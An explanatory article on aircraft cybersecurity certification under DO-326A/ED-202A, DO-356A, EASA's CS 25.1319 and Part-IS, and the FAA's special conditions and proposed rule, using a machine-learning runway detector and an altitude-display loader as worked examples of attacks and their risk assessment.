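# Airworthiness security rules and machine learning: DO-326A, ED-202A, EASA Part-IS and the FAA's cybersecurity rules

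## How aircraft are certified against cyberattack, and how learned components can be attacked

Airworthiness security is the part of aircraft certification that deals with deliberate electronic attack. Before a new airliner enters service, its manufacturer must show the regulator that an intruder cannot endanger the aircraft through its computers, its data links or the laptops that mechanics plug into it. The regulator is the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in Europe and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States. Manufacturers in both places use the same technical standard, published as DO-326A in the United States and ED-202A in Europe. Newer European rules, called Part-IS, also require aviation organisations to manage the security of their own work.

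The standard was written with conventional software in mind, in which a programmer writes every instruction. Aircraft makers now propose components that learn their behaviour from data, such as a program that finds the runway in a camera image. Attackers can target these components in ways that have no close counterpart in conventional software, and specialists disagree about how well the existing rules cover such attacks.

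### Type certificates and approved organisations

Before a new type of aircraft may enter service, its maker needs a type certificate, which is the regulator's confirmation that the design meets the safety requirements. EASA's *From idea to the sky* describes four stages. First, the applicant presents the design, and EASA sets the certification basis, which is the set of rules the aircraft must meet. Second, the two sides agree on how the applicant will show compliance with each rule. Third, the applicant produces the evidence, which takes longer than any other stage. According to EASA's *Aircraft certification*, this work includes analyses, simulations, ground tests and flight tests, some of which EASA's experts attend. Fourth, EASA issues the certificate if the evidence satisfies its experts. The process usually takes five to seven years for a large aircraft.

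The certification basis starts from published specifications for the class of aircraft, which for large aeroplanes are called CS-25. If a design has a feature that the specifications do not cover, the regulator adds a special condition, a rule for that one project. For example, when Airbus built a new kind of fuel tank into the fuselage of the A321XLR, EASA added special conditions on crash safety, fire safety and occupant protection. Until 2020, CS-25 also had no dedicated provision on cybersecurity, and EASA relied on a special condition for the security of aircraft systems and networks, according to its *Explanatory Note to Decision 2020/006/R* (2020).

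A type certificate covers a product, while a separate approval covers the organisation that designs it. EASA treats the two as the pillars of certification. To be approved, a design organisation must show that it has suitable procedures, competences and resources. An applicant for a type certificate must normally already hold this approval, though EASA's *FAQ n.67026* gives an exception for some very light aircraft. Maintenance companies, airlines and training schools need their own approvals.

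If a passenger can reach the flight controls through the cabin entertainment system, the product is at fault. But only the organisation can stop an intruder from altering design files on the manufacturer's server before the first flight, because the aircraft's own defences are not involved. Part-IS addresses this second situation. According to EASA's timetable, its two regulations became applicable in October 2025 and February 2026.

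### Rules, means of compliance and standards

European aviation rules differ in legal force, as EASA's *FAQ n.19026* (2013) explains. Implementing rules, which the European Commission adopts as regulations, bind everyone they address. Certification specifications such as CS-25 are technical standards that EASA adopts. They are not binding in themselves, but they become binding on an applicant once they form part of that applicant's certification basis. An acceptable means of compliance (AMC) is a method that EASA accepts in advance as showing that a requirement is met. Applicants may use another method if they can prove that it meets the intent of the rule.

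Industry standards become part of this system only when a regulator refers to them. Committees of manufacturers, airlines and authorities write them within two bodies, RTCA in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe.

For large aeroplanes, CS 25.1319 requires the applicant to identify, assess and, as necessary, mitigate cybersecurity risks. EASA's *AMC 20-42 Airworthiness information security risk assessment* (2020) describes one voluntary way of doing so. It recognises ED-202A and companion documents on methods (ED-203A, whose American edition is DO-356A) and on security in service. Since the Boeing 787, the FAA has written the same kind of requirement into special conditions for individual projects.

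If ED-202A and its companions offer no method for dealing with an attack on a learned component, the law still requires the applicant to address every risk that could make the aircraft unsafe. The applicant must then devise a method and persuade EASA to accept it.

### Why attack needed a process of its own

Aviation had mature methods for keeping aircraft safe long before anyone worried about hackers. These methods deal with parts that fail and people who make mistakes. Engineers guard against failures by estimating their probabilities and adding redundancy. If a pump has a one in 100,000 chance of failing in a given hour, the chance that two independent pumps both fail in that hour is one in ten billion. To guard against mistakes in software, engineers assign it a design assurance level (DAL) based on how much harm it could do (Aerospace Industries Association, *Considering Security of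 Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Essential in Aviation*, 2024). Level A, the highest, is for potentially catastrophic functions, and higher levels require stricter development and checking.

An attacker upsets both calculations. Someone who can shut down one computer can shut down an identical one the same way, so multiplying their failure probabilities no longer gives the chance of losing both. A programming error that appears only on one input in a trillion may never matter in ordinary service, but an attacker will search for that input. EUROCAE's *Airworthiness Security Methods and Considerations* therefore starts from the observation that existing safety processes had not had to consider intentional interference.

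The security process uses the same severity scale as the safety process. Under AMC 20-42, a risk combines the severity of the effect with the difficulty of the attack, where a safety analysis would combine severity with a failure rate. The security assurance level (SAL), the counterpart to the DAL, grades the rigour of security measures.

Security rules became urgent as aircraft grew more connected. The FAA's 2024 proposed rule, *Equipment, Systems, and Network Information Security Protection*, lists ways vulnerabilities can enter a modern design, including software that mechanics load in the field, maintenance laptops, USB devices, airport networks, satellite links and GPS data. The FAA judged its existing airworthiness regulations "inadequate and inappropriate" for addressing these vulnerabilities.

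The security rules apply to intentional unauthorised electronic interactions (IUEIs). An IUEI is, in short, a deliberate human act that could affect the aircraft through unauthorised access to, or use of, information or aircraft interfaces. The definition in EUROCAE's *Airworthiness Security Process Specification* (2014), the published name of ED-202A, includes malware and the effects that outside systems have on the aircraft's systems through their data, but excludes physical attack and electromagnetic jamming. The standard also does not cover interference that has no effect on safety, such as the theft of passengers' credit card details. The definition was broader in the first edition (2010), which included human action whether intentional or not.

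### An example: the runway detector

This section illustrates attacks on learned components with the example of a detector that finds the runway in a camera picture and advises the crew on the approach. The example is based on the Visual Landing System of the Swiss company Daedalean. EASA used that system as a worked case in its concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (2024).

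A high-resolution camera faces forward from the nose of a light aircraft. Conventional software reduces each picture to a colour image of 512 by 512 pixels, and a neural network locates the runway in it. Conventional software then tracks the result from frame to frame and smooths it. A display shows the pilot how far the aircraft is to the left or right of the correct path and how far above or below it, much as radio-based landing aids do at larger airports. The system also outputs an estimate of its uncertainty. It works only on hard runways, in daylight and good visibility.

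Daedalean collected its own training pictures and stored them on its own infrastructure. In this example, the detector's maker instead buys the pictures from a survey company, which flies the approaches and employs people to mark the four corners of the runway in every picture. The maker trains the network on rented cloud computers, as Daedalean's case also allows, and releases the finished network as a file. A mechanic loads the file into the aircraft from a maintenance laptop at installation and at each update.

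If the detector puts the corners in the wrong place, the display shows a false deviation. It may show an aircraft that is too low as on the correct path, or one lined up with a taxiway as lined up with the runway. The detector's output is only advisory, and the pilot can compare the display with the view outside, but EASA still assumed that Daedalean's system could contribute to failure conditions up to "Hazardous", the grade just below "Catastrophic". It expected more severe failure conditions if a designer connected the system to an autopilot.

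### How the network is made

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic with a very large number of adjustable values, its parameters. At the start these are arbitrary and the output is nonsense. A training program feeds in a picture, compares the corners that the network puts out with the corners that a person marked, and computes a measure of the error, the loss. It then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that makes the loss smaller, and goes on to the next picture. Write *x* for a picture, *y* for the marked corners (the label), *θ* for all the parameters together and *f(x; θ)* for the network's output. Training looks for the *θ* that minimises

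Σ *L*( *f(xᵢ; θ)*, *yᵢ* ),

the sum of the losses *L* over all the pictures in the training set. Nobody writes down what a runway looks like. Whatever the network has picked up about runways lies in the values of *θ*.

The pictures have to cover the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions and inputs that the designers intend the component to handle. For the detector, this includes altitude, distance to the runway, time of day, weather, and the brightness and contrast of the image. Some pictures stay out of training and serve as a test. Daedalean included runways on which the network had not trained in the test, since a good score on familiar runways would prove little about new ones. After the test, the parameters stay fixed, and in flight the aircraft's computer only calculates *f(x; θ)* for each new picture.

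| Stage | Who is in charge in the example | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting pictures | Survey company | Poisoning |
| Marking runway corners | Survey company | Poisoning, through false labels |
| Training | Detector maker, on rented computers | Poisoning of the stored data |
| Storing and loading the parameter file | Detector maker, then the maintenance company | Model tampering |
| Use on approach | Aircraft operator and crew | Evasion; oracle attack |

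### Where the attacks strike

A poisoning attack alters the training data so that the network learns behaviour the attacker has chosen. In the formula, the attacker changes some of the pairs *(xᵢ, yᵢ)*, and the training program, working as intended, arrives at a bad *θ*. For example, an employee of the survey company could shift the marked corners by a few pixels in a fraction of the pictures. A backdoor is harder to notice. The attacker adds a pattern, such as a coloured square beside the runway, to some training pictures and gives those pictures false labels. The network then performs normally until the same square appears in the camera's view, so tests without the square will not reveal the backdoor. NIST (2025), the American standards institute, notes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that for a backdoor of this kind the attacker must control both part of the training data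 and the input to the finished model.

Model tampering changes *θ* directly. An intruder on the maker's server or the mechanic's laptop replaces the parameter file or changes values in it, without touching the pictures or the training. The altered file, like the original, is a long list of numbers that means nothing to a human reader. *Securing Machine Learning Algorithms* (2021), from the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, counts changes to the model as poisoning too, while NIST separates "data poisoning" from "model poisoning". For aircraft it helps to keep the word poisoning for the data, because different companies handle the data and the finished file, under different rules.

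In an evasion attack, the attacker alters the input and leaves the training data and parameters intact. The attacker looks for a small change *δ* to the picture *x* that moves the output *f(x + δ; θ)* far from *f(x; θ)*. ENISA compares such an adversarial input to an optical illusion for the algorithm. An attacker who has the parameter file can compute an effective *δ* directly, using the same mathematics as training but adjusting *x* to increase the error instead of adjusting *θ* to reduce it. The attacker can make the change in the physical scene, without access to any computer on the aircraft. ENISA's example is an image projected on a house that makes a self-driving car brake, and the equivalent for the detector would be paint, lights or sheeting on the ground near the runway.

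An attacker without the parameter file can use an oracle attack, which consists of querying the model repeatedly and studying its outputs. For example, someone who buys a second-hand detector could run it on a workbench, show it thousands of slightly different pictures and record how the detected corners move. This does not itself change anything on an aircraft, but it can yield a working copy of the model or enough knowledge of its weak points to design an evasion attack. EASA therefore asks applicants not to regard it merely as theft of intellectual property.

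## The DO-326A and DO-356A risk assessment, step by step

The security standards that the maker of a runway detector would have to follow trace back to the Boeing 787, according to *A Security Strategy for Avionics Systems*, a paper from Wind River, which sells operating systems for aircraft. The 787 had a new network architecture that covered flight control, the airline's administration, and the passengers' entertainment and internet. The FAA set special conditions for the aircraft that required Boeing to isolate the avionics from anyone in the cabin.

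### How the standards took shape

EUROCAE formed Working Group 72 in 2006, according to *Incorporating DO-326A security airworthiness into software-development life cycle* (Camacho, 2022). RTCA established its counterpart, Special Committee 216, on 26 June 2007. The two groups published DO-326 and ED-202 in 2010 and the revised DO-326A and ED-202A in 2014. *DO-326B / ED-202B Intro to Aviation Cyber-Security White Paper*, from the training company AFuzion, explains that the revision kept only what an applicant must do and left the methods to a companion document. The American DO-356 (2014) and the European ED-203 (2015) took different approaches to those methods, and the groups did not agree on a common text, DO-356A/ED-203A, until 2018.

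EASA adopted Decision 2020/006/R in June 2020, after receiving 287 comments on its draft. According to EASA, the decision turned the old special condition for large aeroplanes into general provisions and extended them to helicopters, engines, propellers and auxiliary power units. The provision for large aeroplanes is CS 25.1319. DMD Solutions' *Cybersecurity Requirements for Airborne Systems* reproduces its paragraph (b), which requires the applicant to supply procedures and maintenance instructions that keep the protection working in service. The decision also introduced AMC 20-42.

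Camacho calls DO-326A mandatory for certification by both the FAA and EASA. For Europe that is too strong, because AMC 20-42 is voluntary.

EUROCAE and RTCA sell the standards. AMC 20-42 is free, but it only outlines the risk assessment. The rating scales and assurance levels are in the paid text of DO-356A, so the public knows them only through researchers, consultants and software vendors who have worked with it.

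### The order of the work

In this invented example, an airliner has two altitude displays, one for each pilot, each with its own computer. Both computers run the same conventional program, which mechanics update by plugging a laptop into a port in the electronics bay. An attacker infects the laptop with malware that alters the program file. After the next update, both displays show the aircraft 1,000 feet higher than it is whenever it descends below 5,000 feet. The applicant's steps follow AMC 20-42.

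Camacho and AFuzion both divide the DO-326A process into seven steps. The applicant writes a certification plan, defines the scope, assesses the risks, decides whether they are acceptable, develops protection, checks that it works, and reports the evidence to the regulator. AFuzion counts 14 activities within these steps, with 62 objectives. Two activities produce the plan and its final summary. The other twelve form six pairs, each with one activity for the whole aircraft and one for a single system.

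If a risk is unacceptable, the applicant adds protection, evaluates its effect and judges the risk again, repeating these steps until every remaining risk is acceptable. The applicant assesses the risks at least twice, first in a preliminary assessment before the design is built and then in a final one after tests have shown how well the protection works.

This work runs alongside ordinary aircraft development. The risk assessment yields security requirements for a system, and engineers pass these down to individual pieces of software and hardware, which the standards call items. The programmers work to DO-178C, aviation's main software standard, which has no security objectives. In *Enabling Airworthiness Security by a Holistic Security Engineering Process*, Blecken, Hintze and God (2024) conclude that manufacturers have to extend their software processes, because following DO-178C perfectly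 would still leave some of the security work undone.

### The certification plan and the security perimeter

The applicant first writes a Plan for Security Aspects of Certification, which explains how it will meet the security requirements and what evidence it will give the regulator. The regulator normally has to approve the plan. According to *Guidelines and Considerations Around ED-203A / DO-356A Security Refutation Objectives* (Butcher, 2021), a report for a British aerospace research programme, approval is not needed if an attack on the system would have no effect on safety, or if the effect would be minor and the regulator agrees to waive approval. The altitude displays do not qualify for this exception.

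Next the applicant defines the assets to protect, which are the functions, data and equipment whose corruption could endanger the aircraft. The security perimeter is the boundary around them that an attacker would have to cross. Everything beyond it is the security environment, including the people and organisations that deal with the aircraft.

*Pen testing avionics under ED-203a* (Lomas, 2025) describes this work from the viewpoint of a company that attacks avionics on behalf of their makers. The team identifies the equipment's assets and interfaces, including USB and Ethernet ports and the debugging connectors that give engineers direct access to a chip. It maps how data flows between them and marks where trust changes, for instance between the passenger cabin and the flight deck. *The Aerospace Security Framework*, a paper from the software vendor LDRA, also considers whether the outside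 device on each connection is trusted, how it proves its identity, and whether it can only read data or also write it.

In the example, the assets include the altitude program, the memory that holds it, and the loader (the onboard software that accepts updates). The maintenance port is on the perimeter. The laptop, the mechanic and the manufacturer's server, where the program file originates, are outside it.

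The applicant has to make assumptions about everything outside the scope of the assessment, and these can decide the result. If the applicant assumes that maintenance laptops are always clean, the analysis leaves out the attack in the example, even though it could still happen. The Italian Ministero della Difesa's *Cyber Security for Air Systems* (2020), a free guide for military aircraft, draws on DO-326A but has its own method. Under that method, analysts who leave the vetting of personnel out of scope must treat the user as a possible part of the attack. The applicant would then have to consider a dishonest mechanic as well as an infected laptop.

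### Threat conditions and their severity

The applicant next identifies how an attack on each asset could affect the aircraft. Each effect is called a threat condition, however the attacker caused it. LDRA recommends considering separately what happens if a function gives false information, stops working or discloses information. For the altitude displays, the main possible threat conditions are that both go blank, one shows a false altitude, or both show the same false altitude.

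The risk assessment uses the safety analysis's severity grades: no effect, Minor, Major, Hazardous and Catastrophic. The Italian ministry's definitions, written for military aircraft, illustrate the differences. A Minor condition slightly reduces safety margins or slightly adds to the crew's work. A Major condition significantly reduces safety margins or significantly adds to the crew's work, and may cause slight injuries. A Hazardous condition could seriously injure people or overload the crew so much that they can no longer fly accurately. A Catastrophic condition could destroy the aircraft or kill someone. According to Lomas, ED-203A requires coverage only of conditions graded Major or higher.

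If both displays go blank, the pilots know at once that they must use another instrument. If one display is wrong, they can see that the two disagree. If both show the same false altitude, the pilots get no warning from the displays and, in cloud, could descend into the ground. Suppose the safety engineers class this last condition as Catastrophic.

LDRA points out that a function-by-function analysis can miss failures that are dangerous only in combination. Here a single attack produces the combination because the mechanic loads the same file into both computers.

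### Threat scenarios

A threat scenario describes how an attacker could cause the threat condition. Blecken and colleagues list its main elements as an origin, vulnerabilities, attack paths, any security measures along those paths, and the resulting threat condition. In the example, the attack originates with a criminal who infects the laptop over the internet. The vulnerability is that the loader accepts any file in the right format. The attack path leads from the laptop through the maintenance port and the loader into the memory of both display computers, and at first it has no security measures.

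One scenario is rarely enough for a threat condition. According to the Italian ministry, the first DO-356 introduced threat trees to find the others. Analysts put the unwanted effect at the top and work downwards through the events that could cause it. Where events are joined by "and", the attacker needs all of them, and where they are joined by "or", any one will do. The analysts then look for cut sets, which are minimal combinations of events sufficient to produce the effect at the top. For the altitude displays, a first tree might contain

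(infected laptop AND loader accepts altered file) OR (access to debugging connector AND ability to rewrite memory).

Each bracket is a cut set. The applicant blocks a cut set by making at least one of its events infeasible. A better loader would block the first but not the second, so the applicant must also disable or protect the debugging connector.

### Rating how difficult an attack is

The next step is to rate the difficulty of the attack, and this rating is used in place of a failure rate. According to Lomas, analysts who follow ED-203A score each vulnerability and each security control on three factors. The last column of the table shows how these factors apply to the example before the applicant adds any protection.

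| Factor, after Lomas | Easier for the attacker | Harder for the attacker | Altered file on the laptop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation means | Public information is enough | Needs insider knowledge | Needs to know the file format and how the program works |
| Window of opportunity | Any time | Only in certain phases of flight | Wide: the malware can wait for the next update |
| Execution means | A layperson with standard tools | An expert with specially built tools | An expert to write the malware, nobody to run it |

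The scores combine into an effective level of protection from 0 (none) to 30 (very high). The analysts calculate this level for every route through the system, including those where the attacker takes over one device to reach the next. Lomas does not give the points for each answer or the thresholds between levels, so an outsider cannot calculate the official score for the laptop. Even so, the factors show that protection is weakest on time and location. The attacker needs skill and preparation, but has months to strike and does not have to be near the aircraft. These factors suit a file on a laptop, but that does not establish that they suit attacks on a trained model.

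LDRA describes another scheme, DREAD, which comes from general software security. It adds scores for reproducibility, exploitability and discoverability to get a probability *P*, and scores for damage and affected users to get an impact *I*. The risk is *P* × *I*, so a catastrophic attack that is hard to carry out can get the same score as an easy attack that is only a nuisance. Aviation authorities have traditionally kept severity separate from probability for that reason, as a matrix does.

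### When a risk is acceptable

DO-356A contains a risk acceptability matrix, in which the applicant looks up the severity of the threat condition against the level of threat. According to Wind River, the matrix helps the applicant determine how many security measures it needs and how good they must be. In their public accounts, Wind River, Lomas, and Blecken and colleagues do not state in words which combinations are acceptable.

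Under AMC 20-42, whether a risk is acceptable can depend on the type of aircraft. EASA gives the example of a threat condition with a Major effect, which may be unacceptable on a large aeroplane, depending on the level of threat and the scenario, but may be acceptable on a large helicopter. For any aircraft, the applicant has to end up with either no identifiable vulnerabilities or only vulnerabilities that an attacker cannot exploit to cause an unacceptable effect.

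The Italian ministry's method is public, and it shows how such a matrix works, although its cells are not those of DO-356A. Analysts grade the attacker's capability from attributes such as experience, knowledge of the system and available means. They grade the system's exposure from attributes such as its architecture, its known vulnerabilities and its protection. Each attribute receives a value, which the analysts divide by the highest possible value for that attribute, and the total gives the grade. The two grades together give a likelihood:

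| Exposure of the system | Very low capability | Low | Medium | High | Very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | Unlikely | Unlikely | Remote | Occasional | Likely |
| Low | Unlikely | Unlikely | Remote | Occasional | Likely |
| Medium | Remote | Remote | Occasional | Likely | Frequent |
| High | Occasional | Occasional | Likely | Frequent | Frequent |
| Very high | Likely | Likely | Frequent | Frequent | Frequent |

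Suppose the attacker in the example has medium capability and the unprotected loader gives the displays high exposure. The attack is then "Likely". The applicant uses a second matrix to combine this likelihood with the Catastrophic severity and determine whether the risk is acceptable. If protection reduces the exposure to low, the likelihood falls to "Remote". The severity remains Catastrophic because the displays would be just as misleading if the attack succeeded.

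The ministry treats the attacker's capability as fixed, since a designer cannot change it. As a result, the likelihood in its table never drops below "Occasional" against a highly capable attacker, however good the protection. The choice of attacker can therefore matter as much as the design. The ministry admits that there is no shared, universally applicable method for grading the probability of a threat.

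### Security measures and assurance levels

The applicant in the example decides it must act. In the passages Butcher quotes, ED-203A favours several lines of defence based on different technical ideas, because nobody can foresee every attack technique. Wind River counts 14 such principles in DO-356A's guidance on designing the whole aircraft.

The main measure here is a digital signature. The manufacturer uses a secret key to calculate a value from the finished program file, then attaches that value to the file. The loader has the matching public key, which can check the value but not create a new one. If the malware changes even one digit of the program, the check fails and the loader rejects the file.

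The applicant adds two further measures. The loader works only when the aircraft is on the ground and a mechanic has set a switch in the electronics bay. After each update, the loader calculates a short fingerprint of the installed program and shows it on its own panel, and the mechanic compares it with a printed list from the manufacturer. The loader does this itself because the infected laptop or the altered program could display any fingerprint the attacker liked. The switch adds little against the attack in the example, because an honest mechanic will set it anyway, but it stops someone from loading software during a flight.

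Each measure then receives a security assurance level. Lomas explains that these levels run from SAL 0 to SAL 3, the strongest, and warns readers not to confuse them with design assurance levels. In the example, the altitude program has a design assurance level and the signature check has a security assurance level.

The level determines how many assurance objectives the applicant has to satisfy. Blecken and colleagues count 39 in ED-203A, of which 32 apply to individual items of software or hardware, and AFuzion counts 118 activities that support them. What the objectives cover is better known, but neither account assigns them to the four levels in its text, so readers would have to buy the standard to see how, say, SAL 2 differs from SAL 3.

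Some of the objectives extend ordinary software development. The programmers must write security requirements, define a security architecture and test the software with deliberately abnormal inputs. They can often reuse their DO-178C evidence, provided that they took attackers into account. For example, when they review the requirements for the signature check, they must also consider whether someone could bypass or tamper with it. One objective that Butcher quotes requires source code to follow a security coding standard, which bans programming constructs that have often led to vulnerabilities.

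Other objectives have no counterpart in DO-178C. Blecken and colleagues list vulnerability identification, refutation, secure deployment and continued monitoring. A manufacturer with an excellent record in safety-critical software may have no staff who have done this work.

### Testing the protection, and trying to defeat it

Under AMC 20-42, the applicant verifies its security measures through analysis, robustness testing, inspections and reviews. When necessary, it also tests them from an adversary's perspective. According to Butcher's summary, DO-326A divides the testing into security requirements tests, robustness tests and vulnerability tests.

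The requirements tests for the loader are straightforward because the testers know in advance what it should do. For example, one requirement is that the loader reject any file whose signature does not match, so the testers change one digit in a valid file and confirm that the loader rejects it. To test robustness, they try truncated files, empty files and a power cut halfway through loading.

ED-203A treats vulnerability testing as part of refutation, in which testers try to disprove the claim that the system has no exploitable vulnerability. It recommends keeping this work separate from verification, because verification starts from requirements while refutation starts from the attacker's point of view. To meet the three objectives of refutation, the applicant must analyse the product for new vulnerabilities, run tests that show how exposed these are, and compare the results with a test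 plan, explaining any discrepancy.

The standard lists five kinds of refutation activity. In penetration testing, specialists try to break into the system. In fuzzing, testers feed it huge numbers of automatically mutated inputs and watch for odd behaviour. Static analysis searches the source code for dangerous constructions, and dynamic analysis monitors the program while it runs. Formal proof uses mathematics to show that certain errors cannot occur. Butcher recommends combining them because each misses problems that another can catch.

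In the example, fuzzing finds a serious flaw. Each update file begins with a header that gives the file's length. The loader reads this number before it checks the signature, and if the number is extremely large, the loader writes data beyond the memory reserved for it. An attacker could use this buffer overflow to run their own instructions and skip the signature check. The signature algorithm is sound and every requirements test has passed, but no requirement covered files with a false length, so nobody tested one.

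The team now has to decide whether the flaw is a vulnerability, which ED-202A defines as a weakness that someone could trigger or exploit to breach the system's security. A bug that no outside input can reach does not qualify. This flaw is clearly exploitable because the fuzzing tool sent its files through the maintenance port, as an attacker would. If the tool had tested the faulty routine in isolation, the team would first have needed to find out whether a file from outside could reach it.

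Butcher urges caution with bugs that look harmless. ED-203A warns that engineers have known about some defects for years before anyone saw how to exploit them, and a later software change can open a new path. Butcher lists four ways to deal with a vulnerability: fix it, protect it with a security measure, rely on protection elsewhere in the aircraft, or accept it because the risk is low enough. Before certification, a fix is usually the best choice. The programmers change the loader to check the length first, and the team repeats the tests.

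The British programme behind Butcher's report found that ED-203A gives no guidance on how much refutation testing is enough. Testers can check a finite list of requirements, but the list of things that should not happen is endless. The usual measures of thoroughness, such as code coverage, do not show when testing is enough either. Butcher describes a set of tests that exercised every condition in every decision of a program and revealed no fault. When the testers ran the same set again without resetting the program between tests, coverage was still 100%, but a buffer overflow appeared.

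An analysis tool can also give false confidence by missing a vulnerability. Under ED-203A, the applicant may have such a tool qualified, that is, formally checked for its purpose. Tools that only carry out attacks during refutation need no qualification. Butcher advises applicants to record every tool's known limits in the certification plan, whether or not the tool is qualified.

After the repair, the manufacturer gives a penetration testing team an infected laptop and several weeks to try to install an altered file. The team fails. An attacker would now have to steal the manufacturer's secret key or find another flaw in the loader, and would also still have to deceive the mechanic who compares the fingerprints. The applicant judges the remaining risk acceptable, records the buffer overflow and its repair in a vulnerability dossier, and sends the regulator a summary of the evidence.

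Some of this protection depends on people outside the manufacturer, so the maintenance instructions must cover how the airline should handle laptops and update the loader's keys, and when it should compare fingerprints. If an airline reports that a display has malfunctioned, the manufacturer must consider whether an attack was the cause. It must also reassess the design when a kind of threat emerges that the original assessment did not cover.

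### The status of revision B

EUROCAE's *ED-202B* (2024) supersedes ED-202A but leaves the process largely the same. The main changes concern change impact analysis, which manufacturers use to decide what security work a modification to a certified product requires. A new appendix contains a questionnaire for this analysis. When EUROCAE (2024) released the draft for comment that January, it explained that applicants needed to know the minimum set of activities for a modification that introduces a security threat to a product certified before there were security requirements. An example would be an airline adding a wireless link to an old aircraft.

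*New Publication* (Goebel, 2024), a notice on EASA's website, dates the European edition, ED-202B, to 17 October 2024. RTCA sells the American edition, DO-326B, alongside DO-326A. The companion document on methods has no revision B. EUROCAE's *ED-202B DO-326B Airworthiness Security* listed a change to ED-203A as a draft, with a target date of September 2025, but EASA's website still referred to ED-203A in July 2026.

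That reference is in Papageorgiou (2026), *ER-042 "Discussions related to Aeronautical Information System Security (AISS) Standards" published*. ER-042 is a EUROCAE document that answers common questions about using ED-202B with ED-203A. The same notice lists the standards that AMC 20-42 recognises, and the process standard on that list is still ED-202A. EASA has therefore not accepted the newest edition, ED-202B, in advance, and an applicant who wants to use it should settle this with EASA when they agree on the certification plan.

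Vendors' accounts of the standards' editions are unreliable. AFuzion writes that DO-326B and ED-202B became the only acceptable means of compliance in 2019, five years before ED-202B appeared. LDRA's *Aerospace security framework* treats DO-326B and ED-202A as equivalents, but DO-326B corresponds to ED-202B, and DO-326A to ED-202A.

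## The FAA's special conditions and its proposed cybersecurity rule

The United States has no rule in force equivalent to CS 25.1319, and the FAA still relies on special conditions. According to its 2024 proposal, the FAA has issued them for every new large aeroplane since the Boeing 787 and for every relevant change to an older one.

### The Boeing 787 and Airbus's objections

The two-sentence conditions for the 787 took effect in January 2008. The FAA (2007) required Boeing to protect the flight-control and airline systems from access by unauthorised sources outside the aircraft, including access that maintenance work might allow. Boeing also had to identify and assess security threats and protect the aircraft from "all adverse impacts on safety, functionality, and continued airworthiness". A separate special condition covered the connection between these systems and the passengers' network.

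Airbus objected that the draft left too much room for interpretation. It argued that if Boeing had to "ensure" protection, the only certain way to comply was to build an aircraft with no link to the outside world. If some vulnerabilities could remain, Airbus wanted to know how to judge whether they were acceptable, asking, "when is an identified risk considered mitigated?" It also asked whether unauthorised access included misuse by an authorised person, and which outside sources an applicant could trust.

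The FAA replied that the right level of assurance depended on the aircraft's architecture, its access points and the threats to each, so the conditions did not prescribe one. Remaining vulnerabilities might need case-by-case assessment. The FAA had written detailed guidelines only for the 787, and it hoped to endorse general guidance from an industry committee later. It adopted parts of Airbus's alternative wording but said the meaning had not changed.

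### What the conditions require

In its 2024 proposal, the FAA sums up the conditions as three requirements. The applicant must isolate or protect the aircraft's systems from unauthorised access from inside or outside. The design must prevent inadvertent or malicious changes to the systems needed for safe operation, and all adverse impacts on them. The applicant must also establish procedures that keep this protection working in service.

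The wording of the conditions depends on whether the threat comes from inside or outside. The FAA's *Special Conditions* (2026) for the Boeing 757-200, published on 1 June, are a recent example of the wording for outside threats. Honeywell is modifying the aircraft so that previously isolated systems can connect to airline networks, the internet, satellite links and the crew's electronic flight bags. The conditions repeat the two requirements for the 787 almost word for word and add a third on procedures for the operator.

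The FAA also issued conditions that month to address threats from inside the aircraft, for another Honeywell modification to a business jet, the Dassault Falcon 900EX. The Department of Transportation describes the new feature as a wireless and wired network that gives sources inside the aeroplane access to its electronic components. The conditions took effect on 18 June, according to PolicyRisk's *FAA Adds Cyber Rules for Luxury Jet Networks* (2026). They require a design that provides isolation or protection from unauthorised sources on board and prevents inadvertent or malicious changes to anything needed for safe flight.

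The FAA now handles such connections as routine, but it still calls them "novel or unusual", which is the legal ground for a special condition. For the 757, it skipped the usual consultation before issuing the conditions because it had published essentially the same ones several times without receiving substantive comments. Even so, it did not publish them until more than 14 months after Honeywell applied in March 2025.

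Special conditions state what the applicant must achieve. A separate document, the issue paper, records how the applicant and the FAA settle the technical questions. In early projects, the applicant wrote a certification plan that followed the FAA's positions in the issue paper, and the FAA approved the plan. After RTCA published DO-326 and its companion documents, manufacturers wanted to use those instead, and the FAA now accepts them. For engines and propellers, the FAA has used issue papers without special conditions. The Aerospace Industries Association's *Aircraft and Propulsion Type Certificates* (2020) argued for a separate cybersecurity regulation.

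### From the 2016 committee report to the 2024 proposal

In December 2014, the FAA asked its Aviation Rulemaking Advisory Committee for recommendations on replacing this case-by-case practice. The committee set up a working group of industry and government experts, including representatives of EASA. The group reported in August 2016 with unanimous recommendations. It drafted a rule for large aeroplanes and recommended similar provisions for engine and propeller controls.

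In 2018, Congress required the FAA to consider revising its certification rules along these lines. EASA adopted the working group's wording in 2020. The FAA published its own proposal on 21 August 2024, eight years after the report. A few months earlier, Congress had given the FAA sole authority to make cybersecurity rules for aircraft, engines and propellers, according to Mondaq's *New FAA Regulations Target Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities in Aircraft Design*.

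The proposal's three main provisions are section 25.1319 for large aeroplanes, 33.28(n) for engine control systems and 35.23(f) for propeller control systems. All three require the applicant to identify and assess the security risks from all intentional unauthorised electronic interactions (IUEIs), mitigate those risks as necessary, and supply the instructions needed to maintain the protection.

The FAA expects the applicant to assess threat conditions, their severity and the likelihood of an attack, and to mitigate the risks through protective mechanisms or process controls. It then decides whether the result is sufficient. A draft advisory circular, the American counterpart to an AMC, describes one acceptable method and refers to the guidance that applicants already use. An applicant who has followed DO-326A for a special condition would therefore do much the same work under the proposed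 rule.

The engine provision covers monitoring and auxiliary equipment as well as the controls. The FAA included this equipment because an attack could corrupt crew displays or the health data that airlines use to decide on maintenance. By that reasoning, the provision would also cover a machine-learning component that predicts engine wear from vibration data, if an attack on it could affect safety.

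The table compares the proposal for large aeroplanes with the conditions for the 757 and CS 25.1319 in EASA's *CS-25 Amendment 25*.

| | Special conditions for the 757 | Proposed section 25.1319 | CS 25.1319 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies to | Honeywell's modification | Applicants for large aeroplanes in general | Applicants for large aeroplanes in general |
| Threats | Access by unauthorised sources outside the aeroplane, and electronic security threats | IUEIs that may harm safety | IUEIs that may harm safety |
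| Assessment | Identify and assess threats | Identify and assess the risks from "all" IUEIs | Show that risks have been identified and assessed |
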